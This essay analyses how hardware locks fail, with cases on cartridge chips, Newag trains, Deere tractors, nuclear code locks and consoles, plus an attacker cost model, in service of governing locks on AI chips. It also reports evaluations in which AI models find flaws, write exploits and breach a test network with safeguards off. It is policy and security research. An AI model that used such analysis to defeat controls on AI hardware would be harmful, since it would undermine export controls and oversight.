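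Making compatible cartridge chips became an ordinary industry. The printer and the cartridge both contain what is needed for authentication, so a firm can buy a few of each, take them apart and sell a chip that passes the check. Printer makers can change the check with a firmware update. In September 2016 many HP printers began to reject other companies' cartridges. HP apologised for not explaining this better and offered an optional update to remove the check, but it kept using such checks in other printers. The chip makers then had to produce new versions, which raised their costs but did not drive them out of business.

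Phone repairers often move a small chip from the old screen to the new one so that the phone still reads the original screen's serial number. This takes skill and several extra minutes on every phone. Pairing therefore hinders independent repair even when repairers know how to defeat it.

### Trains that stopped after independent servicing

A repair lock came to light in Poland after an independent workshop, SPS Mieczkowski, won a contract to service a regional railway's trains. The railway, Koleje Dolnośląskie, ran Impuls trains made by Newag, and they would not start after the workshop serviced them. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* says that the railway's six longest trains were out of service and that each one cost the workshop more than $1,000 a day in penalties. Newag blamed a "safety system" that did not appear in 20,000 pages of instructions. Someone at SPS searched online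 for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a team known for winning hacking contests.

SPS's fines eventually reached 2 million zloty (about €462,000), according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023). The railway concluded that SPS was incompetent and sent trains back to Newag, which charged an extra fee and found that they worked.

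Dragon Sector read the software from the trains' controllers and reported finding code that disabled the trains under particular conditions. Some trains locked after standing still for 21 days, or when GPS placed them at an independent workshop or a competitor's yard, according to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor*. Woźniak's *Newag admits* describes one train that locks itself on 21 November, unlocks on 1 December, and locks again from 21 December to 1 January. Its independent servicing had been due in November 2021. A program that checked separately whether the month was at least 11 and the day at least 21 would produce this pattern, so a programmer may have meant the train to stay locked from 21 November onwards and made a mistake.

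The hackers unlocked most trains by changing stored settings. They did not alter the software, because any change would have required new safety certification before the train could carry passengers. The train with the date lock needed a software change, so they left that lock in place, and the certification rules protected it better than any cryptography in the controller did.

Newag denies that it installed the locks. Its spokesman told Woźniak that the source code contained no such function, and the company suggested that competitors had tampered with the trains. In its white paper, Newag (2025) accuses the hackers of knowingly infringing its copyright and endangering passengers. But in its lawsuit against SPS and Dragon Sector, the company states that the hackers installed no modified software. Woźniak points out that they could therefore hardly have added the locks, and that Poland's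 computer emergency team found their analysis trustworthy. Newag has not convincingly explained how else the code got there.

In the suit, which first came before a Warsaw court in August 2024, Newag seeks almost 6 million zloty. The case depends on *Top System*, a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors, even by disabling a function. Newag argues that changing a setting was not a repair, so the hackers had no right to decompile anything. This argument seems weak, because the hackers had to understand the program to know which setting to change. Krechetov and Savenkova, in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, report that SPS planned a counterclaim and that Polish prosecutors and the competition authority had taken up the matter.

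Other operators had been paying for unlocks without knowing what was wrong. According to the speakers' abstract in Calendify's *We've not been trained for this*, some told a parliamentary group that they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, a job that took ten minutes.

### How courts and legislatures narrowed the protection

American courts had begun to limit the DMCA's reach over spare parts in 2004. Lexmark, a printer maker, had sued Static Control, which sold chips that let other companies' cartridges pass Lexmark's authentication. The trial court banned the chips in 2003, but an appeals court lifted the ban the following year. It reasoned that Lexmark's check only stopped the printer from working and did not control access to the printer's software, because any buyer could read that software directly from the printer's memory. The obvious response for manufacturers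 was to encrypt the software as well.

Chamberlain, the garage-door opener maker, had sued Skylink over a universal remote control that worked with Chamberlain's openers. Another appeals court ruled for Skylink in August 2004. It held that homeowners were entitled to use the software they had bought with the opener, and that the DMCA covers only circumvention that has a reasonable connection to copyright infringement. But in 2010 a third appeals court, whose territory includes California, refused to require any such connection, so a manufacturer's chances may depend on where it sues.

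Apex, a Chinese maker of compatible chips, bought Static Control in 2015 and led a group that bought Lexmark for $3.6 billion in 2016.

The Librarian of Congress first exempted repairs to cars and tractors in 2015 and later extended the exemption to many consumer devices. The exemption did not make it legal to sell circumvention tools, so it mostly helped people who could find or write their own. Contracts could also prohibit some of the repairs it allowed. Motherboard reported in 2017 that an October 2016 Deere licence agreement forbade nearly all repair and modification of the software.

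State laws instead required manufacturers to share their tools. Colorado passed one for farm equipment in 2023. In 2024 Oregon became the first state to restrict parts pairing, over Apple's opposition, and that autumn Apple began letting owners approve used genuine parts themselves. An EU directive that took effect in July 2026 bars makers of phones and several other products from using hardware or software to obstruct repair without good reason. Minnesota and California left game consoles out of their repair laws, after years of industry warnings about piracy.

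### The American case against Deere

The FTC and two states sued Deere in January 2025, and three more states joined the following month. They argued under competition law that Deere had used its control over the software to monopolise repairs, so they did not need to show that farmers had a right to break the locks.

Farmers had already brought their own suits. In April 2026 Deere agreed to pay $99 million to settle claims on behalf of more than 200,000 of them, with no finding of wrongdoing (Arnold & Porter, *John Deere’s $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape*, 2026). That averages less than $500 each before legal costs are deducted. Tsai, in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (2026), quotes a report that farmers would recover 26 to 53 per cent of the overcharge, which implies a total of roughly $190 million to $380 million.

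The FTC's settlement followed on 8 July 2026. For ten years, Deere must give farmers and independent repairers the same repair software and information as its dealers, including the ability to pair new parts. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026) says the price must take account of what farmers and repairers can afford, so that Deere cannot make the tools too expensive to use. Some functions, such as reprogramming parts without an internet connection, were not due until 31 December 2026, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*.

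Deere has to share a new kind of repair tool only once more than half of its American dealers have it. Ferguson's reason for this threshold is that a tool used this widely is no longer experimental. Deere could give a valuable tool to 49 per cent of dealers indefinitely without having to share it, though it would then be withholding the tool from most of its own network.

Neither settlement was final in late 2026. The FTC's order still needed a judge's signature in early August, but Deere had agreed to comply in the meantime, according to Tallahatchie News' *FTC settlement would expand John Deere repair access*. The farmers' settlement had preliminary approval, with objections due by 4 December and a hearing on 19 January 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer and former lead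 plaintiff, objects that the compensation is inadequate.

404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* says the FTC's deal includes no money for farmers but protects repair much better than the farmers' own settlement. The difference in protection may not matter much, because Deere and the farmers have since agreed to interpret the repair provisions of both settlements identically. Lipton (2026), in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair*, reports questions about why the government did not go to trial, since a judgment could have guided cases against other manufacturers. The settlement binds only Deere and does not cover all of its machines. A Chicago landscaping contractor has sued the company over similar restrictions on construction equipment, according to Farm Policy News.

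The locks remain, so a new part will still need pairing, but a farmer will be able to pay for the official tool instead of looking for a cracked one.

### Do resented locks fail sooner?

Steil argued that console makers made skilled opponents by blocking Linux. Repair locks can also turn people with no interest in hacking into opponents. SPS had a lawful contract, so it could hire Dragon Sector openly, and the hackers could present their findings to members of parliament. Static Control could advertise, employ engineers and defend itself in court. Someone selling pirate DirecTV cards could do very little of this. Deere's customers found allies in five states and in a federal agency that pursued the case under both a Democratic and a Republican president.

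However, owners' resentment of a lock is a poor guide to when it will fail technically. Gamers had every reason to welcome Nvidia's mining limiter, but miners were getting round it within months because doing so was profitable. Farmers complained about tractor locks for about a decade, yet Sick Codes's attack never became a product. In these cases, the money at stake and the difficulty of the attack explain more than resentment does.

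Legitimacy seems to matter more after a lock is first broken. If most people think the workaround is fair, companies can sell it openly, judges look for reasons to allow it, and politicians may require the manufacturer to provide an official one. Public sympathy can also lead a manufacturer to open a lock that attackers have not broken. Deere gave up exclusive control of its software because of lawsuits, even though most of its tractors had never been hacked.

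The locks that anger the most owners also tend to cost them the most, so it is hard to separate resentment from money as a motive. Official access offers a partial test. If demand for cracked service programs falls where farmers can buy the real one, the restriction on repair was sustaining that market. If it doesn't, buyers may have wanted something Deere will not sell them, such as a way to disable emissions controls. A September 2026 report quoted by Tsai said about a thousand people a day used Deere's official tool, and called this low. But most farmers don't repair a tractor every day, and if each used the tool on two days a year, a thousand users a day would represent about 180,000 farmers.

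Rules built into AI chips could divide their opponents in a similar way. If a data-centre company needed the manufacturer's approval to replace a failed chip, it could openly hire engineers to find a workaround and complain to a regulator. A smuggler trying to evade export controls could do neither, but might buy the workaround once it was on sale.

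## Code locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. PALs are the usual example of a hardware-enforced restriction that has held. The United States began installing them in the early 1960s, and there is no public record of anyone bypassing one on a deployed weapon. No console or phone lock has lasted nearly as long, even though a hostile government would presumably pay far more for a working bomb than anyone would for an unlocked console. But armed guards have always protected PALs, and people who know the locks well disagree about how long one would hold without guards.

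### Accidents, theft and unauthorised use

William Stevens worked on these problems for three decades, mostly at Sandia National Laboratories, which designed the locks. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), he distinguishes safety, which means preventing accidental detonations, from physical security, which means keeping possession of the weapon. If physical security fails, use control has to stop someone who has the weapon from setting it off.

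Engineers can set numerical targets for safety. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. Stevens thought such figures would be meaningless for use control, because the risk depends on who is attacking. Unlike an accident such as a lightning strike, a thief looks for the weakest point in a design.

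Strong links and weak links are safety devices. A strong link is a tough barrier that keeps electrical energy away from the parts that would set off the weapon. It opens only for one particular pattern of signals. The pattern doesn't have to be secret, but it must be unlike anything a fire or a short circuit could produce. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early in an accident. In a fierce enough fire the strong link would eventually fail, but by then the weak link would have made the weapon inoperable. Modern weapons have two independent strong links. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in an accident, both would fail about once in a million accidents.

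A PAL's code does have to be secret. Sandia kept PALs separate from the safety devices, partly because crews need to release them at different times. A crew should unlock the PAL soon after receiving authorisation, so that the weapon is ready, but the safety devices should stay in place as long as possible.

### Kennedy's directive of June 1962

Until the mid-1950s, the United States could control its weapons by keeping the nuclear material out of them. A civilian agency held the material and released it only in preparation for war. Newer designs used the material more efficiently but sealed it inside, so anyone who took a weapon also got the nuclear material.

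By then the United States was also placing weapons with its NATO allies. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited an airbase where one young American soldier guarded American bombs hung under West German aircraft. Agnew recalled asking the soldier what he would do if the pilots tried to take off without permission (Burr, 2014, *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*). The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew told him to shoot the bombs.

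Agnew had recently seen a coded switch that a Sandia engineer had invented as a safety device, and realised it could also control the use of weapons. Many in the military saw no need for it. General Partridge's task force judged the existing safeguards against seizure adequate, according to *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a 1961 memorandum to President Kennedy. The armed services also objected to the lock's original name, "prescribed action link", and had "prescribed" changed to "permissive".

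Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. On 6 June 1962 he ordered PALs for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those held by American forces. The programme would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes the advice that Kennedy received from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four possible aims, in order of difficulty:

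1. stopping a lone psychotic
2. meeting the legal requirements for American control
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis
4. making a weapon useless to a group or government that had seized it

Wiesner expected the available locks to work well against a lone psychotic and to deter troops. They could not fully achieve the fourth aim, which would need a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. He also noted that the codes could be kept at any level of command, even with the American officer looking after the weapon. Leaving them with that officer would make the weapon as ready to use as an unlocked one, with no more control than before.

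### Making the lock hard to go round

The first locks were mechanical, with three-digit combinations. Later ones had four digits, so two people could each know half. Coded switches inside the weapon followed, and over the next decades their codes grew to six and then twelve digits. At one guess every ten seconds, a thief could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours. Trying every six-digit code would take nearly four months. Later locks also limited the number of wrong guesses, which helped more than the extra digits. If a lock with a six-digit code disabled the weapon after ten wrong guesses, the thief's chance of success would be one in 100,000.

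A thief might ignore the code and try to wire around the lock. The early designers made this harder by burying the switch deep inside the weapon. In 1961 Livermore, another weapons laboratory, began work on a system that would make the weapon useless if anyone tampered with it. Sandia took over this work in 1963 and finished it about two years later, but according to Stevens the technology then went unused because it had no customer.

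Some weapons now have an active protection system, which detects tampering and automatically damages critical parts. Some also have a command disablement system, which lets troops disable the weapon. The Department of Defense notes that neither system is on every weapon.

The general principle is to make the device depend on the lock. A glitch could get an Xbox 360 past a failed check, but no glitch would make a Blu-ray player show a film without the decryption key. Outsiders have speculated that the code in modern PALs similarly supplies information the weapon needs to work properly, but the real designs are secret.

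Sandia also employed people to attack its own locks. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, tried for about two weeks to work out the code on a prototype of the first switch, and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same Sandia division as the switch's inventor, then found a way to do it. Stevens concluded that deep knowledge of the technology might matter more in such tests than independence from the designers. The public knows of this demonstrated break only because the government declassified Sandia's history.

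### Locks that the military did not want

A lock that prevents unauthorised use can also prevent authorised use if it breaks or the code doesn't arrive. The batteries in the early PAL equipment were unreliable, and Stevens wrote that some officers resented the locks for decades. Safety devices met similar resistance. In one case the Air Force kept bombs on alert in Europe with one of their two safety features bypassed, because its ageing F-4 aircraft could not send the necessary signal in flight.

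Installation was slower than Kennedy's schedule suggests. Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary, recalled that when two NATO members clashed in 1974, the defense secretary learned that many short-range weapons still had no PALs. In 1981 about half of the American weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. The Navy used no PALs at sea and relied instead on procedures that involved much of a submarine's crew.

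The best-known dispute concerns Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in silos in the United States. In August 1963, the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for it, pending a feasibility study, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Robert McNamara, the defense secretary at the time, later said he had personally made sure that the missiles got the locks. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, told him otherwise. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Blair claimed that the Strategic Air Command had set the locks to eight zeros so that they could not delay a launch, and that every crew knew it.

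Ten years later the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 manual required crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 in normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. By March 1978 the checklist included a step for entering an unlock code.

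Blair also quoted the Strategic Air Command's history for 1977, which explains the change. The command wanted to let one of the two officers in a launch centre sleep on duty, so it had to make sure the other could not launch missiles alone. It therefore removed the enabling code from the launch centres, and crews would receive it only with a launch order.

The Air Force's denial could be literally true if the zeros were only the switches' resting position and the equipment stored the working code elsewhere. Even then, the lock would not have stopped the crews, because the official history shows that the code was in the launch centre until 1977. For about fifteen years the crews had everything they needed to launch, and the main safeguard was the rule that two people had to be present. This lock was on the launch system, not in the warhead, so the episode is not evidence of how well a PAL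 resists tampering. It does show that a lock can be useless without anyone breaking it, if the people it restricts have the code.

### What the record can support

Each step in the argument from permissive action links (PALs) to other hardware is weaker than it looks. The argument is roughly that nobody has bypassed a PAL, so PALs must be extremely hard to bypass, so a civilian lock of the same quality would also hold.

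As with iPhone exploits, a successful bypass might stay secret, whether a foreign government managed it or the United States found the flaw itself. More importantly, there may have been no attempts. No thief is publicly known to have taken a weapon with a PAL, so there are no known failed attacks from which to judge the lock's strength. Sandia's tests are better evidence, but most of the results are classified.

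Experts disagree about how long the locks would hold if someone seized a weapon. In a 1987 book on these controls, Peter Stein and Peter Feaver reported a belief that even a national laboratory with the weapon's drawings could not detonate one of the newer designs without the code. The question became pressing in July 2016, when officers at the Incirlik airbase in Turkey, which stored several dozen American bombs, took part in a failed coup. Wesley Clark, a former NATO commander, told the Los Angeles Times (*How a stockpile of America’s nuclear weapons got tangled up*, 2016) that a captured bomb would be as useless as a block of concrete. Robert Peurifoy, who had designed the first use controls for weapons in Europe, said the locks might only delay a terrorist. If the United States lost custody, he expected a detonation eventually, though "not overnight". The journalist Eric Schlosser, quoted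 in Consortium News' *Turkey’s Nukes*, thought that someone with the right tools and training could get past the controls within hours.

Peurifoy's experience gives his view more weight than Schlosser's, although he had retired and the newest locks may be better than those he designed. His view also fits the official language. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes PALs as delaying deliberate unauthorised acts, and the Department of Energy's *Use Control* defines the term as "precluding or delaying" an unauthorised detonation.

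Delay is useful because the government plans to get the weapon back. Its security standard requires troops to deny access to weapons and, if that fails, to regain control immediately. At Incirlik, a thief would have to get through double fences and into an underground vault, then move a bomb nearly twelve feet long under fire from guards. Suppose a skilled team would need three days to defeat a PAL. If troops recovered the bomb within one day, the lock would have held long enough. A company that kept an AI chip for five years could defeat the same lock in the first week and use the chip freely for the rest of the five years.

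A thief with a single bomb would also have little chance to practise, because the first mistake might disable it. Gaasedelen could restart an Xbox One as often as he liked, and buy another if he ruined it.

Several features of PALs would transfer to civilian hardware. Designers can make a chip's normal operation depend on a secret that the owner doesn't have, limit wrong guesses, and have their own engineers attack the design, as Sandia did. They can also keep the unlocking keys away from the owner, which the case of the Strategic Air Command's crews shows is essential.

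Self-disablement would be harder to apply to AI chips, since chip owners, like the military, need their equipment to work. If false alarms disabled one chip in a thousand each year, the owner of 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them, or $3 million worth at $30,000 each. The owner could probably tolerate this loss, which is 0.1 per cent of what the chips cost. A fault that disabled a whole production run at once would be much worse, and fear of such a fault might lead a manufacturer to make the sensors less sensitive.

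The guards are the hardest part to reproduce for AI chips. The United States had about 180 bombs in Europe in 2016 and kept them in the custody of its own troops, even at allied bases. An AI company would have far more chips, in its own buildings, and could spend years trying to defeat the locks. A lock that only delays the company would help if someone else noticed the tampering in time and could either take the chips back or withhold something the company still needed.

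## How long restrictions last and what attackers gain

For each of 22 restrictions, the table gives the number of months from first sale to a demonstrated break and to a packaged one.

| Restriction | First sale | First public break | Usable by non-experts | What failed | Repairable after sale? | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption | Early 1997 | About 30 | About 30 | Exposed player key, weak cipher | No | Playing and copying films |
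| HDCP 1 | 2000 (specification) | 127 | About 142 | Related device keys | No | Research |
| Blu-ray and HD DVD encryption | Spring 2006 | 9 | By 14 | Keys in PC players | Later discs only | Copying films |
| Ultra HD Blu-ray encryption | 2015 | About 24 | About 24 | Disc keys leaked, cause unclear | Unclear | Copying films |
| DirecTV H card | Late 1996 | Probably under 12 | Probably under 12 | Smart card | By replacing cards | Free television |
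| DirecTV P4 card | 2002 | None known | None known | – | – | Free television |
| Xbox | Nov 2001 | 6 | Unknown | Key on a readable bus | No | Linux |
| Xbox 360, hypervisor | Nov 2005 | 13 | Unknown | System software | Yes | Linux and homebrew |
| Xbox 360, start-up hash check | Nov 2005 | 69 | Unknown | Correct code, under glitching | No | Homebrew |
| Wii | Nov 2006 | 13 | By 49 | Exposed memory, faulty hash check | Partly | Homebrew |
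| PlayStation 3 | Nov 2006 | 38 | 45 | Hypervisor, then USB code | Yes, until the signing keys failed | Homebrew, copied games |
| PlayStation 4 | Nov 2013 | 26 | About 50 | System software | Yes | Linux, copied games |
| Xbox One, boot ROM | Nov 2013 | 148 | Not yet | Correct code, under glitching | No | Research |
| Switch, boot ROM | Mar 2017 | 13 | About 13 | USB recovery code | No | Homebrew |
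| PlayStation 5 | Nov 2020 | 23 | 23 on old firmware, 70 on most | System software | Yes | Homebrew, copied games |
| Switch 2 | Jun 2025 | 16 | Not yet | System software | Yes | Homebrew |
| iPhone boot ROM, A5 to A11 | Oct 2011 | 95 | By 115 | USB recovery code | No | Jailbreaking, forensics |
| iPhone boot ROM, A12 and A13 | Sep 2018 | 93 | Unknown | USB controller | No | Research |
| Intel SGX attestation | 2015 | About 30 | None known | Speculative execution | Yes, with new keys | Research |
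| Mining limiter, second version | May 2021 | 3 in part, 12 in full | 3 in part, 12 in full | Recognition of mining | Unclear | Mining income |
| Deere service software | Unknown | 2017 or earlier | 2017 or earlier | Copied dealer program | No | Repair |
| Nuclear code locks | Early 1960s (installed) | None known | None known | – | – | – |

The entry for Ultra HD Blu-ray counts DeUHD, a copying program on sale in 2017, years before Batori's team broke the system through Intel's enclave. The "not yet" for the Switch 2 is a judgement call. Its jailbreak is public, but Mirchandani (2026) stressed in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* that it was not a one-click hack.

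These intervals depend more on the cause of failure than on the industry. On the Xbox 360 alone, the hypervisor failed after 13 months and the start-up hash check after 69. Designs that left a valuable secret where owners could read it mostly failed early, and makers could rarely repair them. HDCP fits this pattern even though its key appeared late, because Crosby and colleagues had explained how to break it nine years earlier.

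Flaws in system software took between 13 and 38 months to emerge on five consoles, and an update could fix each of them. Flaws in boot ROMs often took much longer, partly because attackers usually need a copy of the code to look for mistakes, and chips are designed to keep it from being read. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) reports that several researchers got the code from the Switch's processor by disturbing the voltage so that the chip skipped the instruction that locks the boot ROM against reading. Glitches that made correct code misbehave appeared last, after 69 and 148 months. The flaws that took longest to emerge therefore tended to be ones that updates couldn't fix.

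Nvidia's mining limiter failed for a different reason: miners could change the behaviour it was meant to recognise. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), a proposal for licences on AI chips, predicts that licensing will be simpler to build than the limiter because a licence check does not need to tell workloads apart.

### Why the average misleads

The nine consoles in the table lasted an average of 33 months before their earliest break. Without the Xbox One, the average falls to 18.5 months, while the median falls only from 16 months to 14.5.

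At the end of 2025, this calculation would have had to account for two consoles that were still unbroken, the Xbox One after 145 months and the Switch 2 after nearly seven. Leaving them out would have discarded the longest survivor, while treating them as broken on 31 December would have counted two failures that hadn't happened. Statisticians call such cases censored. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way of handling them, counts each console for as long as it was observed. Each time a console breaks, the method calculates the fraction of consoles under observation that survived, and multiplies these fractions together.

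| Months after launch | Unbroken consoles under observation | Number broken | Estimated share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 = 89% |
| 13 | 7 | 3 | 89% × 4/7 = 51% |
| 23 | 4 | 1 | 51% × 3/4 = 38% |
| 26 | 3 | 1 | 38% × 2/3 = 25% |
| 38 | 2 | 1 | 25% × 1/2 = 13% |

The estimate includes the Switch 2 at month 6 but not at month 13, because it had not been on sale that long. The estimated share of consoles still unbroken first fell below half at 23 months, which is the median, and then stayed at 13 per cent for as long as the Xbox One remained unbroken. Including the two breaks of 2026 lowers the median to 16 months, and the Switch 2 alone causes that change. Because one console can move the median by seven months, an estimate from nine consoles is only a rough guide.

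The result also depends on what counts as a break. *Nintendo Switch 2 Vulnerability Uncovered One Day After Launch* (Dollosa, 2025) described an exploit that ran basic custom code on the Switch 2 but gave no wider control. Counting it would cut the console's time from 16 months to one day. If only breaks of the boot ROM count, then among the five newest consoles the Switch failed at 13 months and the Xbox One at 148, and the other three have no widely documented break. The same method then puts the surviving share at 80 per cent from month 13 to month 148.

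All these figures overstate how long restrictions lasted, because some breaks were kept secret. When fail0verflow released its own exploit for the Switch's boot ROM, it wrote in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* that several people had already found the flaw independently. The group had worried that publishing would help pirates, and it published partly because a modchip team might do so first. The Switch's restrictions had therefore been broken in private some time before April 2018.

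The record also overrepresents famous failures, which attract talks, lawsuits and news stories. A lock on an obscure set-top box may leave no record whether it held or not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a hardware security expert who said that whenever researchers had obtained a hardware security module, the kind of device banks use to guard keys, they had broken its guarantees. This is worrying, but researchers publish their successes more often than their failures. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says more cautiously that there has been limited evidence of tamper-proofing working in practice.

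Time on sale is also a poor measure of attackers' effort. Hotz got into the PlayStation 3's hypervisor after five weeks' work, when the console had been out for more than three years. Nintendo's GameCube (2001) had weak security but lasted a year before it was hacked, because much of the hacking community was busy with the Xbox. fail0verflow had dismissed the PlayStation 4 as a glorified PC before deciding it was worth attacking. By contrast, *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (2019) describes work that began when the Switch went on sale.

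Months of skilled work, including unsuccessful work, would be a better measure of how long a restriction lasts than calendar time. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* mentions numerous failed attempts on that console, but there is no public tally of the hours people spent on them.

### When an attack pays

COSIC's distinction between the cost of discovering an attack and the cost of applying it can be extended into a simple model of incentives. An attack pays when

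*N*·*v* > *F* + *N*·*c* + *L*

where *N* is the number of devices, *v* the gain from unlocking each one, *F* the cost of finding the break, *c* the cost of applying it to each device, and *L* the expected penalty, meaning the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If *v* is greater than *c*, this is the same as

*N* > (*F* + *L*) / (*v* − *c*)

Suppose *F* is $5 million, *v* is $1,000, *c* is $500 and *L* is zero. Each device then contributes $500 towards the cost of discovery, so the attacker breaks even at 10,000 devices. That is a small share of a popular product's sales. According to the programme of the December 2010 Chaos Communication Congress, over 40 million Xbox 360s and over 35 million PlayStation 3s had been sold, so 10,000 devices would be about one Xbox 360 in 4,000 or one PlayStation 3 in 3,500.

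Raising *c* can protect a device more cheaply than raising *F*. If *c* rose from $500 to $900, the threshold would rise to 50,000 devices. Making the flaw harder to find would have the same effect only if it raised *F* from $5 million to $25 million. Once *c* exceeds *v*, no number of devices makes the attack worthwhile.

For miners, *c* was almost zero because they only had to download a program. The full unlock of May 2022 was worth about $125 per card before Ethereum mining ended. At March 2021 prices, it would have been worth nearly $1,200 per card over a year. If finding the unlock cost $250,000, which is only a guess, the work would have broken even with 2,000 cards at $125 each, or about 210 at $1,200. But the company that paid for the work did not collect the whole gain. If it kept 2 per cent of the $125 as a fee, it would have needed 100,000 cards to break even.

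Penalties matter more to people who sell console hacks. Gary Bowser earned about $320,000 from Team Xecuter and agreed to pay Nintendo $14.5 million. If a seller like him actually had to pay that sum, a 2.2 per cent chance of being caught would cancel the earnings, even without a prison sentence. For an anonymous seller in a country that does not enforce the law, *L* may be close to zero.

Console makers also reduce *v*. The Hacker News reported that Nintendo bans modified Switches from its online servers. Prado argues that for owners who value online play, losing it outweighs any benefit of a jailbreak.

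The farmers' settlement with Deere implies an average overcharge of roughly $950 to $1,900 for each of 200,000 farmers. If an unlock saved a farmer $1,000 after the cost of applying it, and cost $5 million to develop, 5,000 customers would be enough to cover that. The model seems to predict that someone would have turned Sick Codes's attack into a product. Nobody did, probably because farmers could already get cracked copies of the dealers' program. *F* has to mean the cost of the cheapest way to bypass the restriction, which here was copying a file from a dealer's laptop. Now that Deere has agreed to sell its tools, *v* is only what a farmer saves by not buying them.

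Forensic work can be profitable even with a single device. The FBI reportedly paid $900,000 to unlock one iPhone, so a firm with no other customer could have spent almost that much looking for a flaw and still made a profit. The firm also faced little legal risk, since the phone's owner had agreed to the search. After axi0mX published the checkm8 exploit, *F* for phones of that generation fell almost to zero, and forensic firms had to pay only to turn the exploit into a reliable product.

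### Attackers who do not need a profit

The model works badly for hobbyists because it treats effort as a deterrent, and they may enjoy the effort. fail0verflow described the PlayStation 4 as "hard enough to be interesting, and easy enough to be practical". Somewhat stronger protection may attract such hobbyists more than weak protection does.

Academic researchers earn publications and reputation from breaking a restriction, and they need only one device. Manufacturers can also pay them to look for flaws. Hajhamid guessed that Nintendo's rewards for reporting flaws had already drawn many people to the Switch 2's browser software, which was one reason he looked elsewhere. A government may want intelligence or a military advantage that has no market price, and it is unlikely to prosecute its own engineers. O'Gara and colleagues warn that secretly evading rules on AI chips could bring both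 economic and military advantages.

Once one of these attackers publishes a working method, the next attacker spends almost nothing on discovery. If *L* is also zero, attacking even one device is profitable as long as *v* exceeds *c*. The model is therefore better at predicting who will spread a break than who will find it.

### AI and the cost of finding a flaw

Most of *F* is skilled labour, and AI models can now do much of it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested an Anthropic model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand searches cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which search would succeed.

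An attacker who finds a flaw must still turn it into a working exploit. The same model took hours to write exploits that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, while its predecessor had managed two in several hundred attempts. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, were most concerned by the model's ability to combine several partial exploits into a complete attack. Console and phone makers rarely publish their code, but keeping it secret offered limited protection. Carlini and colleagues had the model reconstruct source code from finished programs, and it found firmware flaws that gave full control of smartphones.

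Other testers have measured rapid progress. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of security task that leading models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would grow more than tenfold over the 16 months that the Switch 2 lasted. Digital Today reported that in another AISI test, GPT-5.5 reverse-engineered a program in about ten minutes, a task that might take an expert 12 hours.

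*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, is closer to the problem of locked devices because its challenges used current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successful runs cost substantially less when both models were priced at the same rate. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

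That limit may not last long. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network. Breaking into a company network is different from breaking a boot ROM, but AISI had reported the first success on a much weaker network only in April.

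If AI cut *F* from $5 million to $500,000 in the earlier example, the threshold would fall from 10,000 devices to 1,000. AI would reduce *c* less where someone has to open each device and solder a chip inside. It should therefore help attackers most with software exploits, which cost almost nothing to apply.

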